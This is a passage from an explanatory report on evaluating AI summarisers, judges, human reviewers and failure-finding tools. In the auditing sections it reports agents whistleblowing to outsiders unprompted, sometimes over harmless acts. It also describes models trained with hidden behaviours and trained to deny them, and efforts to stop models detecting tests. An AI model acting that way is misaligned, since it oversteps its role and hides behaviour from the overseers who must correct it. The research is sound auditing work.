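Borrowed rubrics can also mislead. Hisada and colleagues compared their adapted rubrics with a plain machine translation of the originals. The two versions ranked 18 models in nearly the same order, but their verdicts differed on 17.7% of the criteria the team had changed. Grading the same answers twice changed only 7.3% of verdicts. A British bank that adopted an American rubric for complaints might choose the right model and still misjudge many individual summaries.

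*SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, says that a rubric "fixes in advance what counts as performance". This makes the experts clearly responsible for the standard, but it also limits what the rubric can find. Hisada and colleagues likewise note that rubric grading can miss errors nobody anticipated.

### LLM judges

Experts may write a rubric, but an LLM judge usually applies it. The judge receives a prompt containing the file, the summary and a criterion, and returns a verdict. Before relying on those verdicts, the bank should *calibrate* the judge by comparing its verdicts with experts' labels for the same summaries. Experts make mistakes too, and their criteria may change as they read, so the bank should also recheck a sample of their labels.

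Overall agreement is a poor way to report the result. Suppose 10 of 200 labelled summaries leave out a vulnerability that the customer disclosed. A judge that passes every summary agrees with the experts 95% of the time but catches none of the ten. The bank should therefore report how many faulty summaries the judge catches and, separately, how many good ones it rejects. Ten faulty summaries are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. If the judge catches eight, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The bank can make more faulty examples by deleting the sentence that mentions the vulnerability from good summaries.

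In recent studies, LLM judges often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. On PRBench, two of the three judges tested had an average kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, close to the 0.589 among the experts themselves. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, reports 79% agreement between its judge and three legal experts, with a kappa that is also 0.589. A judge that agrees with experts this well can still make different mistakes from theirs. *SoK* also found that several legal benchmarks report only agreement between judges, or no agreement figures at all. One had validated its judge on three exam scripts, all of which had passed.

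A judge can also do well on one criterion and badly on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study that compared five LLM judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining several judges helped little. *AI Consilium* recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion. At the bank, a judge's good results on "states the refund the customer wants" would be little evidence that it can assess "reports any vulnerability the customer discloses".

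Researchers have found that LLM judges tend to favour longer answers and that some, when comparing two answers, favour whichever comes first. Leigh Bates of PwC, in a guest article for AI Verify Foundation's report, warns that a judge may be biased if it uses the same model family as the system under test, though PwC had not observed this in its own work. Judges can also be too lenient. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), they gave credit for legal concepts that were similar to the right one but not the same. A judge looking for the husband's death might similarly accept "family difficulties". In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), strong judges came close to the agreement of individual physicians but rarely abstained, so the bank can't count on a judge to refer doubtful cases to a person.

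Whether a model can judge work that it couldn't do itself depends partly on how fully a rubric specifies what to look for. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), an LLM judge's scores for financial tasks correlated with expert grades at 0.204 when it had no rubric and 0.627 when it had one. Someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for quality scores, which may have made the judge look worse without the rubric. The quality of the rubric matters too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that judges were about 27% more accurate with criteria from experts than with criteria from a model.

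This evidence is indirect, because neither comparison separates tasks the judge could have done from tasks it couldn't. But it fits what one would expect at the bank. A judge can tell whether a summary mentions the husband's death just by reading it. To decide whether the summary includes everything relevant, the judge has to recognise that the death is relevant, which the summariser failed to do. If the same model writes and judges the summary, it may well make the same mistake twice.

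### Testing facts and decisions separately

Changi General Hospital in Singapore found a way to rely less on a judge. Its tool reads colonoscopy reports and lab reports on any tissue removed, summarises the findings and recommends when the patient should have the next examination. The recommendation should follow the US Multi-Society Task Force guidelines. The hospital had been scoring the summaries with a popular open-source metric, but it wanted to know whether the scores matched its experts' judgment.

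The tool extracts eight facts from the reports, including the number and size of polyps, which are growths in the bowel. If each fact counts equally, a summary with one wrong fact scores 88%, even if that error makes the summary unsafe. For example, a summary might list two small adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, when the patient has five. Under the task force's 2020 guidelines, the patient should return in three years, but a doctor relying on the summary would recommend waiting seven to ten.

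AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the testing firm SoftServe split the problem. The hospital's experts labelled about 100 anonymised past reports with the correct facts and recommendations. The hospital changed its prompt slightly so that the tool would list the eight facts in a fixed format, and SoftServe turned the guidelines' decision rules into a program. It then ran four tests:

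- It compared the extracted facts with the experts' facts.
- It compared the tool's recommendation with the experts' recommendation.
- It checked the extracted facts against each other. If the tool found no adenomas, for example, it should not report a size for the largest one.
- It fed the extracted facts into the program and checked whether the tool's recommendation followed from them.

The comparisons with experts use reference answers. The hospital could get these because a polyp count has a right answer even when a whole summary doesn't. The other two tests don't need reference answers, so the hospital could also run them on new reports.

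The hospital kept its scores confidential, but AI Verify Foundation reports some lessons. Sometimes the recommendation was right although one of the facts was wrong, which can happen when different findings lead to the same recommendation. For example, an adenoma of 10 mm or more calls for a return in three years, whether the patient has one other small adenoma or two. A test of the recommendation alone would have passed those summaries, though the same mistake could have led to the wrong advice for another patient. SoftServe also found that its program had missed some edge cases in the guidelines, so the oracle needed testing too.

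The whole exercise took about 30 hours. The researchers acknowledge that 100 documents can't capture the variety of real reports, and mention 1,000 as a possible number for estimating accuracy in practice. Because they changed the prompt, they tested a slightly different version of the tool from the one that writes paragraphs for clinicians.

The bank could have its summariser fill in fields for the amount, date, requested remedy and any disclosed vulnerability, then use a program to check that each disclosure leads to the right procedure. But like the hospital's eight facts, the fields would cover only what the experts had thought to include.

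### Which checks can flag an unlisted failure?

Each check answers a question that someone thought to ask, and some questions are broader than others. Suppose nobody at the bank has thought of bereavement. Whether a check flags the overdraft summary then depends on what it compares:

| Check | When it would flag the missing death |
|---|---|
| Rule | Never, because a rule has to name what it looks for |
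| Metamorphic relation | When the omission depends on something the tester changes, such as the order of the documents |
| Repeated runs or several models | When at least one summary includes the death |
| Source check on the summary | Never |
| Source check in reverse | Almost always, but among dozens of harmless omissions |
| Rubric with specific criteria | Never |
| LLM judge with an open question | When the judge recognises that the death matters |

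Comparing summaries works best on failures that appear in some summaries but not in others. If the tool leaves out every death, however the file is arranged and whichever model writes the summary, only the reverse source check or an open question has much chance of exposing the omission.

If the bank's software reports only that 6% of summary pairs differed, that figure won't reveal that a summary left out a death. Somebody has to read the pairs that raised alarms, notice that one summary in a pair mentions a death and the other doesn't, and realise that the bank doesn't yet have a category for this kind of failure.

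## How well do human reviewers catch errors?

Human review covers two jobs. Before release, reviewers read a sample of outputs to learn what kinds of faults a tool produces. In daily work, the person who uses an output signs it off and has to catch any faults in that one output.

Pre-release reviewers and complaint handlers work in conditions that differ as much as their aims. A reviewer at the bank has the customer's letter beside the summary, ten minutes for each file and a reason to expect faults, while a handler has a queue of complaints and a tool that is usually right. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a hospital pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI tool to draft 7,545 clinic notes over two months in 2024 and formally evaluated 356 of them (4.7%). The safety of the other notes depended on whatever checking each physician did while finishing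 them.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can test how well reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in AI drafts and counting how many the reviewers correct. Biro and colleagues did this in a 2025 study of replies to patients' messages. According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary-care physicians 18 messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician addressed all four. Even so, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

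Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). They missed the errors in a larger share, so some physicians must have edited a draft and left the error in it. The bank therefore can't treat a handler's edits as proof that she checked the facts.

The study was small, and physicians might take more care over real patients, or less at the end of a long day. But radiologists also relied heavily on wrong advice in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the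 suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

Law students did better in a study that used real defects. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, asked 66 of them to review debt-collection cases in which the defendant had not responded. They had up to ten minutes to check each case against seven legal requirements. Students without AI caught about three-quarters of the defects. Those with an AI assistant, which gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted its evidence, caught about 84%. They corrected most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

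The students had 80 minutes of training and a list of what to check, which may explain much of the difference between them and the physicians. For every requirement, more than half of the unaided students' objections were false alarms. The court's own attorneys spend an average of about four minutes on each case. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

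Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment with bank staff, and the figures from medicine and law may not apply to them, partly because experimenters plant errors densely to get enough data. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes a test with 127 planted errors and a check of 800 ordinary reports that found 117 real ones. The researchers treat the results on planted errors as a stress test because those errors were denser. In Biro and colleagues' study, 22% of the drafts were faulty. Handlers using a tool that is wrong once in 100 files would have much less reason to stay alert.

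Review can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a finding that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word often looks wrong on the page, so it is easier to catch than a fact missing from a fluent summary.

### Omissions and unexpected faults

A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists, but nothing in a draft shows which cases it leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. For the overdraft complaint, the reviewer would have to read the widow's letter.

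The physicians' results complicate this argument. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. The LLM judges in the paper's own study did much worse on omissions. They scored a clinical note below a clean version in 79% to 94% of pairs when the note contained added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was missing a fact (chance is 50%). Omissions may therefore be a bigger problem for machine reviewers than for people. But the physicians caught both kinds of error at a low rate, and four faulty drafts are too few to settle the question.

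Reviewers can miss something unexpected even with the source in view. In an experiment described in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. Missing the gorilla did no harm because it had no medical meaning, but a handler looking for amounts and dates could read past "my husband had died" in the same way.

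### Why attention falls as a system improves

*Automation complacency* is the tendency to stop checking a system that is right most of the time. *Automation bias* is the related tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it.

Even a careful person might become complacent when faults are rare. Suppose a handler takes ten minutes to check a summary against its file and catches every fault. If 12% of summaries are faulty, she finds one for every 83 minutes of checking. If the tool improves until only 0.1% are faulty, she finds one for every 167 hours, which is more than four weeks of full-time work. Each time she finds no fault, she may think she could have skipped the check.

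If handlers check less carefully when a tool improves, the better tool can leave as many faults in use as the worse one. Suppose 12% of summaries are faulty and handlers catch 60% of the faults. Then 4.8% of all summaries are faulty and still used in a decision. If the fault rate falls to 6% but handlers catch only 20% of the faults, the result is again 4.8%.

American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (June 2026) reports a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US bank professionals on which human factor most threatens their AI safety framework. Automation bias was the most common answer at 34%, ahead of misaligned incentives at 27%. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer said that staff who are rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. Leigh Coney, a consultant, said that a draft with the right structure and a professional tone matches an expert's idea of good work, which inclines the expert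 to accept it. These are opinions about the risk, and the survey didn't measure how often reviewers miss errors.

Experiments support the claim that people over-rely on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Warnings may not prevent this. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. These experiments don't measure how steeply checking declines as accuracy rises. To measure that, researchers would have to vary a tool's error rate and see how many errors reviewers caught at each level.

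### Measuring disagreement between reviewers

If two experienced handlers review the same summaries, they will give different verdicts on some of them. The bank can measure their agreement as a plain percentage or with Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure, which has this formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each reviewer kept her own pass rate but gave her verdicts at random. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 summaries:

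| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 summaries, so pₒ = 0.90. By chance, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the summaries and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so pₑ = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is "moderate" agreement on the scale that Worledge and colleagues use. Although the reviewers agree on 90% of the summaries overall, they agree on only five of the 15 that at least one of them failed.

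Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If each reviewer had failed half of the summaries and they had still agreed on 90, pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8. The bank should therefore check the pass rates before comparing kappas from two batches. Kappa can also be much lower than the agreement rate. In Worledge and colleagues' study, legal annotators agreed 92% of the time on whether the papers proved the balance owed, but kappa was only 0.50.

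Neither measure shows whether either reviewer is right. If both overlook the husband's death, the overdraft summary still counts as one of the 85 they agree on.

When reviewers disagree, the bank needs to know why. If reviewer A noticed half a sentence that B skipped, B only has to reread the letter. If both saw the same fact but disagree about whether it belongs in the summary, as with the father who died four years ago, the bank has to set a policy. They may also agree that the summary is faulty but disagree about how serious the fault is.

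A written scale can help reviewers agree on severity. In Fox and colleagues' study, two language models that graded the importance of medical facts without a rubric had a kappa of 0.177. With a written rubric, kappa was 0.662, but that test also used different models and more facts. Two clinicians later applied the rubric to 32 findings. Their grades matched the existing ones exactly on 25 and were never more than one grade away. Written criteria won't remove every disagreement, since physicians still disagreed over HealthBench's criteria.

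### Combining several verdicts

Suppose five reviewers score the overdraft summary out of 5. Four don't notice the omission and give it 5, 5, 5 and 4. The fifth has read the letter closely and gives it 1. The average is 4, which may well be a pass, and anyone who sees only the average won't know that the fifth reviewer found a new type of failure.

Average ratings can hide low scores. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated AI-written summaries. The average for correctness was 3.56, above the 3.0 that the researchers treated as a baseline for acceptable drafts. But the surgeons gave 17 scores of 1 and 18 scores of 2, mostly for apparent errors in dates.

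Majority voting has the same weakness when most reviewers miss a fault. The table compares three reviewers under different rules, assuming that they work independently:

| Rule | Catches a fault each notices 80% of the time | Catches a fault each notices 30% of the time | Flags a good summary that each wrongly fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 22% | 0.7% |
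| Any single objection | 99% | 66% | 14% |

A majority vote is more likely than a single reviewer to catch an error that most reviewers notice, such as a wrong amount, but less likely to catch one that few notice, such as a missing bereavement. Worledge and colleagues had good reason to use a two-thirds majority for their legal labels, because they had fixed the requirements in advance and weren't looking for new ones.

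Escalating a summary whenever even one reviewer objects catches more of the faults that few reviewers notice, but it also produces more false alarms. Of 500 good summaries, about 71 would go to a senior handler, who would need about 12 hours to check them at ten minutes each. The bank can spare that time before release. To reduce the work, it could escalate only objections that a reviewer rates as serious or that fit no existing criterion, and settle the rest by majority vote.

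Discussion can combine the strengths of both rules. The reviewer who saw the death can point to the sentence, and the others can check it in seconds. But a junior handler may give way to two confident seniors, or the group may decide that the point is too minor to record. Reviewers should therefore write down their verdicts before they meet, and the bank should keep the original objections even if the group overrules them.

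### Can a firm rely on users to report failures?

Once the summariser is in use, the bank might hope that handlers and customers will report what reviewers missed. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about which failures of generative AI they recognise. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot, Waso, to illustrate 12 kinds of failure, and eight specialists in responsible AI checked which kind each represented. In one scenario, a user asks for nut-free recipes and Waso suggests one containing a cereal with nuts.

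Participants were widely aware of failures visible in an output, such as hallucinations, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, when developers design and release a system, such as improper data collection. Many also thought that users and the public should help draw attention to the risks.

The survey measured the general public's awareness, not whether people notice failures during a day's work, but it suggests which reports the bank can expect. A handler who knows that language models make things up may report a strange refund figure. She is less likely to report that the scanner skipped a page, because she sees only a summary that looks complete. The widow sees only a standard reply and may not know that the bank used a summariser. If she complains again, she will probably say that the bank ignored her husband's death, and someone at the bank will have to trace her complaint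 back to the summariser. A month without reports is therefore weak evidence that the summaries are sound.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The evidence is strongest for checking outputs against the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a clinician read a summary saying that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because of "worsening control". The full record showed that the patient had tolerated the lower dose and that the repeat blood test hadn't happened yet. The invented reason was plausible, so reading the summary alone would probably not have exposed it. In Worledge and colleagues' experiment, students who were given quoted evidence beside each recommendation were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than unaided students.

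Quoted evidence doesn't show what a summary left out. Fox and colleagues found that LLM judges detected omissions better when they listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the more sensitive of their two methods flagged only 36.9% of notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones. A handler could do something similar by reading the letter and noting what matters before opening the summary. Fox and colleagues didn't test this on people, and it would use up much of the time the tool is supposed to save. American Banker quotes Patrick Hall of George Washington University as saying that an AI agent might prepare loan documents in three minutes and leave someone with 11 hours of checking. The bank could require this fuller check for a random sample and for high-risk complaints. For the rest, it could show the letter beside the summary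 and make corrections quick to enter, since people correct less when it takes effort.

Independent double review also has some support, though the evidence comes partly from AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best one caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when reviewers pool their findings. If two physicians each missed two-thirds of errors independently, both would miss 44%. But two handlers with the same training and the same screen are likely to miss some of the same errors. Radiology departments already use double reading, and *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* describes it as costly and imperfect, adding that even experienced radiologists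 miss up to 10% of subtle but consequential errors. The bank would get more from a second reviewer who can't see the first one's verdict, and the overlap between their findings also helps to estimate how many errors both missed.

Coney advises firms to check reviewers' attention by occasionally inserting errors into AI outputs, counting how many the reviewers catch, and sharing the anonymous results with the team. He also suggests recording how confident reviewers are, because high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. The physician experiment shows that planted errors can reveal weak review, but Coney gives no trial results on whether planting them regularly makes people more alert.

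Planting a convincing omission takes some care. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. The others often failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. The bank would also have to withdraw each file containing a planted error before anyone used it to decide the complaint. If a handler catches every planted wrong date, that is little evidence that she would notice when a bereavement had been left out.

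Rotating reviewers has been recommended but apparently not tested. Coney recommends moving reviews between teams, naming a weekly "AI skeptic" and bringing in outside experts, who haven't grown used to the tool. But in the mammography experiment, the most experienced readers were best at resisting wrong suggestions. The bank may therefore lose more than it gains if rotation replaces a complaints specialist with someone who has never handled a bereavement case.

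Reminding staff of their responsibility is easy but may do little. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring in which telling users that the final decision was theirs didn't help, but showing them several separate ratings of each candidate instead of one overall score did.

Time limits have the least direct evidence. Limiting how long one person reviews without a break is a reasonable precaution, given how much tired annotators miss. A minimum time per file is harder to justify, because a handler can leave a summary open without reading it. The bank can at least work out whether its targets allow enough time for a proper check. Trained research assistants in Worledge and colleagues' study took an average of 14.1 minutes to apply the guidelines to a case, more than three times as long as the court's attorneys have. If checking a summary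 against its file takes ten minutes and the bank's targets allow three, most handlers will sign off summaries without reading the letter.

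## Can software find failures nobody anticipated?

Software can find failures that nobody had listed, but people usually have to guide its search and review the results. In tests where researchers hid faults or requirements from such software, most versions found between a third and three-fifths of them. Finding even a third of the failures its staff had missed would help a bank a lot if its handlers have three minutes for each file, but real failures may be harder to find than planted ones.

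### Searching where errors cluster

In 2016 Lakkaraju and colleagues published what they believed was the first algorithm for finding unknown unknowns, in the older sense of errors that a classifier makes with high confidence. The algorithm selects cases and people only have to label them, whereas in Beat the Machine people had to think of inputs that would fool the model.

Suppose the bank had a classifier that sorted complaints into "routine" and "possibly vulnerable customer". The costly error would be a vulnerable customer whom it confidently marked as routine, so the search covers only confident "routine" verdicts:

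1. **Partition.** The algorithm groups complaints that have similar features and similar confidence scores, and gives each group a short description, such as "phone transcript, card payment".
2. **First round.** A person labels one complaint from each group.
3. **Choice.** For each group, the algorithm adds the average reward so far to a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for groups it has sampled less. It then picks a complaint at random from the group with the highest total.
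4. **Reward.** The person labels that complaint. An error earns one point, a correct verdict earns nothing, and the algorithm deducts a charge for the labelling either way. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

This is a *multi-armed bandit* method, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. The researchers tried it on a cat-and-dog classifier trained on images in which all the dogs were black. The algorithm kept returning to groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and used fewer labels on white cats. It came closer to an ideal search than either random selection or checking the least confident predictions first.

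The method works only if errors form clusters that the available features can describe. In three of the four datasets, the researchers created the clusters themselves by removing a group of examples from the training data.

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that the bandit earns as much for another copy of an old error as for a new kind. In their own test with cats and dogs, the first five errors that the best bandit strategy found were very similar photographs, mostly of tabby cats near a cage. They proposed rewarding coverage instead:

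U = Σₓ c(x) · max sim(x, q)

The sum runs over every case x in the search. The classifier's confidence in x is c(x), and sim(x, q) is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between x and an error q that the search has found. For each x, only the most similar error counts. Suppose the search has found a misclassified phone transcript with a similarity of 0.9 to the other transcripts and 0.1 to the scanned letters. Finding a second misclassified transcript might raise the similarity for the other transcripts to 0.95, a gain of 0.05 each. Finding a misclassified letter might raise the similarity for the letters to 0.9, a gain of 0.8 each.

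On four datasets, a search built around this reward scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit. It reached 48% to 74% of the score of a search that knew in advance where every error was. The comparison with the bandit favours the search, because the bandit was not designed to maximise this measure.

*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) points out that these searches need correct labels on demand and a realistic confidence score. The bank has neither for the complaints summariser, but it can still use the strategy with a reader's verdict in place of the label and no confidence score. If the first ten phone transcripts yield four faulty summaries and the first ten typed letters yield none, the reader should spend most of the next hour on transcripts, with an occasional typed letter in case ten were too few to reveal a fault. Better sampling won't help,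 though, if the reader overlooks a fault such as the missing death.

### Models that write tests and question systems

Language models have made it possible to search for failures without labels or confidence scores. In the simplest arrangement, a model proposes test inputs and a person accepts, rejects or edits them. The team runs the accepted inputs, and the model writes variations on any that expose a failure. In Lee and Kahng's experiment with students, software of this kind roughly doubled the share of test comments that exposed a failure.

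At the bank, a handler might give the model a letter containing "since I lost John". The model might propose "my late husband", "now that I'm on my own" and "the executor told me to write". The first two test the failure the handler already has in mind. The third is more valuable because the team may not have considered complaints from a dead customer's executor. The handler could easily reject it as off topic, so someone should look through the rejected proposals too.

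An *auditing agent* does more of the work, because it also runs the tests and adapts to the results. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes one that the AI developer released for anyone to use:

1. A person writes a seed instruction in ordinary language, describing a situation and what to look for.
2. An auditor model invents the users, documents and tools that the situation needs, and holds a conversation with the system under test. It can change approach, or rewind the conversation and try again.
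3. A judge model picks out quotations from the transcript, writes a summary and scores the conversation on up to 36 default dimensions, one of which is a catch-all for anything concerning.
4. People read the transcripts with the most interesting scores, revise the instructions and run the tool again.

For the complaints summariser, the seed might describe letters in which the customer mentions in passing something that should change how the bank treats her. The auditor would write the letters itself, so the bank would have a record of the facts the auditor deliberately included. This makes omissions much easier to check than in a real file. The team still has to think of the seed, but this description is broader than "bereavement", and a model could suggest examples.

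Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. In some conversations, models acting as agents inside fictional companies tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. Researchers read transcripts of one model, identified four factors that might explain this, and designed further tests. They found that models sometimes tried to report acts that the scenario made plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic had already seen whistleblowing in earlier audits, but Petri supplied enough examples for people to notice patterns in it.

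Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) divided the work in a similar way in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They thought of the scenarios and read the transcripts themselves, and used Petri to run the scenarios. They warn against comparing models by failure rate, because they had adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models. Another model might have a low failure rate only because they hadn't found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

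Petri has some weaknesses that would matter to a bank. Anthropic found that models in 2025 were good at turning one seed into many variants but not at inventing strategies from scratch. Newer models may do better. Early versions of the auditor also asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities should know about a problem, and so tested whether the model would take a hint. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gives Petri auditors different resources, such as code or transcripts of the target's earlier work, and reports that the findings can depend on these resources. A bank comparing audits from March and September should therefore give the auditor the same materials both times.

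An observation by Anthropic also supports open notes over fixed forms. Judge models sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned even though the rubric ruled that out. Adding looser categories, such as "warrants attention", sometimes reduced the problem. A judge of complaint summaries could have a similar category for anything odd that fits none of the bank's criteria.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The company's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested.

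### Grouping and summarising traces

Software can also look for patterns in existing traces. It converts each trace, or a model's short description of it, into a list of numbers and groups the traces whose numbers are close. A model then names each group, and a person reads the names and opens a few traces from any group that looks strange. The method resembles the partitioning in Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm but needs no labels.

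Grouping the summaries wouldn't reveal that one left out a bereavement, because the overdraft summary looks like any other summary about a charge. The bank would do better to group the statements that summaries leave out. If each summary leaves out about 45 statements, 40,000 files would produce 1.8 million omissions, of which about 100 concern a recent death. With 500 groups, the average group would contain 3,600 statements, so those 100 would probably end up in a larger group labelled something like "family circumstances".

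The bank could make them easier to find by also counting how often the summariser keeps statements of each kind. It almost never keeps a branch's opening hours and almost always keeps the refund, but it keeps only about half of the statements that mention a death. Such inconsistency suggests that the prompt doesn't make clear what to do with those statements, so groups like this are worth reading first. The count would miss a type of fact that the summariser always drops.

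### Hunting for planted behaviours

To measure how well software finds unlisted failures, researchers need failures that they know about but haven't described to the software. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was withholding information when users might harm animals, and another was praising the work of researchers at one company while treating everyone else normally. The team combined two methods of instilling the behaviours with two methods of training the models not to admit to them, which gave four versions for each behaviour.

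An investigator agent, itself a language model, then questioned each version. It knew that the model had a hidden behaviour but not which one, and it could make ten guesses at the end. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right, and ran the agent 16 times on each version with each set of tools:

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
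| Conversation plus summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Conversation plus a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation plus a helper model that wrote many varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tools made the model produce text in unusual ways and tried many inputs at once. In one case, the investigator had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model kept inventing users who worked at the favoured company, which led the investigator to the bias. Tools that read a model's internal workings did worse, and a bank that buys access to a model usually can't use them.

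Success rates varied widely with how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

The result for Petri summaries is a reason to be careful with summarised traces in general. With the summaries, the investigator found agreement with users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found concern for animals in only 37, down from 60. It asked the model about a third as many questions as it did without them, and in half of the runs it used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Some summaries described a planted behaviour, enthusiasm that grew over a conversation, but the investigator misread it as flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that finding evidence of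 a behaviour is easier than identifying the behaviour. A reader at the bank could have the same trouble with a group of complaints called "family circumstances".

People have attempted the same task. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an audit in which researchers trained a behaviour into a model and four teams, who weren't told what it was, used auditing tools to look for it. Three of the teams found it. Four teams and one model are too few to tell whether people do better than software.

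### Machine-written test suites

AuditBench concerns general behaviour in conversation. A bank also wants to know whether machine-written tests cover its own rules. Luong and Sanyal (2026) examined this question in *REGATTA* for AI agents in finance, insurance, healthcare and banking. They drew up 25 requirements for each of five combinations of industry and country, three in the United States and two in Vietnam. Three language models then wrote 180 test suites of 30 scenarios each, using four kinds of prompt. For each requirement, an LLM judge decided whether any scenario in a suite tested it.

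On average, a requirement was tested in 34% of the suites for its industry and country. Five of the 125 requirements were tested in more than 90% of suites, and 60 in fewer than a quarter. The models reliably wrote tests about money laundering and privacy, but no suite covered 22 of the requirements, including consumer disclosures, such as the annual percentage rate on a loan, and ratios that measure a bank's financial strength.

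The researchers also planted 25 faults, five for each combination, by writing them into the instructions of an AI agent. One agent, for example, used a reporting threshold of $15,000 where the rule says $10,000. A judge first read the scenarios and decided whether any of them should expose each fault. The researchers then ran the scenarios, and the judge decided whether the agent's responses did expose it. The ranges below cover the suites from the three models:

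| Planted fault | Should expose it, on reading | Did expose it, when run |
|---|---|---|
| Missing regulation | 78–87% | 95–98% |
| Wrong threshold | 32–75% | 57–72% |
| Wrongly calculated measure | 18–22% | 38–43% |
| Acting outside the agent's role | 17–45% | 18–35% |
| Weakness to manipulation | 30–70% | 17–28% |

When run, the suites exposed about half of all the faults, whichever model had written the suites. Scenarios that looked likely to reveal a weakness to manipulation often didn't. The suites exposed calculation errors more often than their scenarios suggested, because a faulty calculation could turn up in responses to unrelated scenarios. This is encouraging for finding unlisted failures, since a broad set of tests can expose faults that none of them targeted.

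But the judge was told which fault to look for. The results show how often the responses contained evidence of a fault, but someone reading them at a bank would have to notice it without being told what to look for. The judge was also somewhat lenient. A financial expert checked 50 of its verdicts on scenarios and disagreed with seven, all cases where the judge had accepted a scenario that the expert rejected. In a separate check, the expert agreed with all 25 "not covered" verdicts, which supports the finding that the suites had real gaps.

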